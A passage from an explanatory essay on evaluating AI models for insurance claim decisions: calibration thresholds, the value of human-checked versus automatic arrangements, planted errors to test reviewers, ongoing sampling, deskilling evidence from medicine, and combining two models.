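Collecting the correct answers to test an AI against can also be slow. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers selected 25,000 women from each British screening service and allowed up to 39 months for a cancer to appear or the next screening to take place. Local databases sometimes lacked interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so the researchers added known cases to match each service's reported rate. Without that step,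 the test would have overstated the accuracy of an AI that missed those cancers.

After recalibration, the insurer can compare the models' discrimination. The AUC is a useful summary, but the insurer's decision depends on how many answers clear the 86% threshold and how many of those are wrong. All of S's answers clear it, at 90%, and 100 in 1,000 are wrong. Of 1,000 answers from W, 600 clear it and 12 of those are wrong. A model could have a higher AUC than W and still be less useful if it mostly separated right from wrong among answers that staff would check anyway.

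The next step is to put a value on each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Errors left per 1,000 claims | Value per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 40 | £6,000 |
| Accept every answer from S | 100 | £10,000 |
| Accept W's confident answers, check the rest | 28 | £13,200 |

The insurer should also find out which assumptions this result depends on. W stays ahead of S until a check costs more than £18, so a moderate mistake about staff time wouldn't matter. Staff accuracy matters more, because W's advantage disappears if staff get fewer than 88% of its doubtful claims right, and those claims could well be harder than average.

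That makes 88% the figure to test with the insurer's own staff. If staff decide 96% of these claims correctly, a test on 100 of them should usually rule out 88%. The insurer could randomly assign staff to work with no model, with S or with W, and record their final decisions and the time they take. If staff do worse with W's suggestions than without them, the insurer can hide W's answer on doubtful claims and let staff decide alone.

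Planted errors are most useful when real ones are rare. Nearly half of W's doubtful answers are wrong, so staff who check them already see plenty of mistakes. If staff had to read all of S's answers, they would see one error in ten, and with a still better model a manager might wait months for enough errors to judge their work. Planting wrong answers shows sooner whether people notice them, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands did. The best errors to plant are probably the model's own past mistakes, shown with the confidence it gave them originally, since invented errors may be easier to spot. Planted errors should be few and spread over weeks, because people who expect one in every batch will look harder than usual. The insurer also has to remove them before anyone pays a claim.

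Once a model is in use, the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of the answers it accepts. Suppose it checks 300 of W's confident answers every quarter. At 98% accuracy, it should find about six errors. If it investigates whenever it finds 11 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of quarters. If accuracy falls to 95%, it will notice within the first quarter about 88% of the time. The insurer should also repeat the local tests after every update, since the mammography software shows how much a new version can change the meaning of a score.

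The people's accuracy can change as well. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a before-and-after study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When they worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Other changes over the same period could explain some of that fall. But the insurer's calculation depends on its staff being right 96% of the time, so the insurer should occasionally test them on claims without the model's help.

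### Using both models

The insurer could use both models by running W on every claim, accepting its confident answers and passing the rest to S. Such arrangements cut costs in the studies of Jev.

Whether this improves decisions depends on S's accuracy on the claims where W has low confidence, which may be much lower than its average. Suppose S is right on 98% of the 600 claims where W is confident and 78% of the other 400, which makes 90% overall. If the insurer accepts all of S's answers to those 400 claims, it ends up with £10,000 per 1,000 claims, the same as with S alone. It saves the expense of running S on 600 claims, but its decisions are no better. Sending the low-confidence claims to S instead of staff is worthwhile only if S is right on more than 86% of them, the same as the acceptance threshold.

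A better plan may be to run S on the doubtful claims too, and send staff only those on which the models disagree. Suppose both models are right on 200 of the 400 doubtful claims and give the same wrong answer on 20. They agree on 220, and 91% of those answers are right. The insurer can accept these answers and have staff check the other 180 claims. The value rises from £13,200 to £14,280, before subtracting the cost of running S, and staff have less than half as many claims to check.

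The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, and models often make the same ones. If S and W gave the same wrong answer on 40 doubtful claims instead of 20, only 83% of their shared answers would be right. That is below the threshold, and accepting those answers would reduce the value to £12,560. The insurer therefore needs a record of how often the models are wrong together. Since other language models usually repeated Jev's most confident errors, a second model of a similar kind may add little.

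### When the model acts alone

If no staff are available and the model has to decide every claim, accuracy matters most. S would still be worth £10,000 per 1,000 claims. W would be worth nothing, because its 800 right decisions would earn £16,000 and its 200 wrong ones would lose the same amount.

The ranking can change if the system can safely decline a case. If W decides only the 600 claims it is confident about and leaves the rest undecided at no cost, it is worth £10,800, slightly more than S. But if each undecided claim costs the insurer more than £2 in complaints or delay, S is better again. A smaller loss from errors also favours S. At £40 per wrong decision, S would be worth £14,000 and W £11,280, even if undecided claims cost nothing.

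A rule for systems that act alone should require information on the error rate among the cases they decide, the share of cases they decline, and what happens to the declined cases. Declining can itself be dangerous, for example if a self-driving car that is unsure stops in the fast lane instead of a lay-by.
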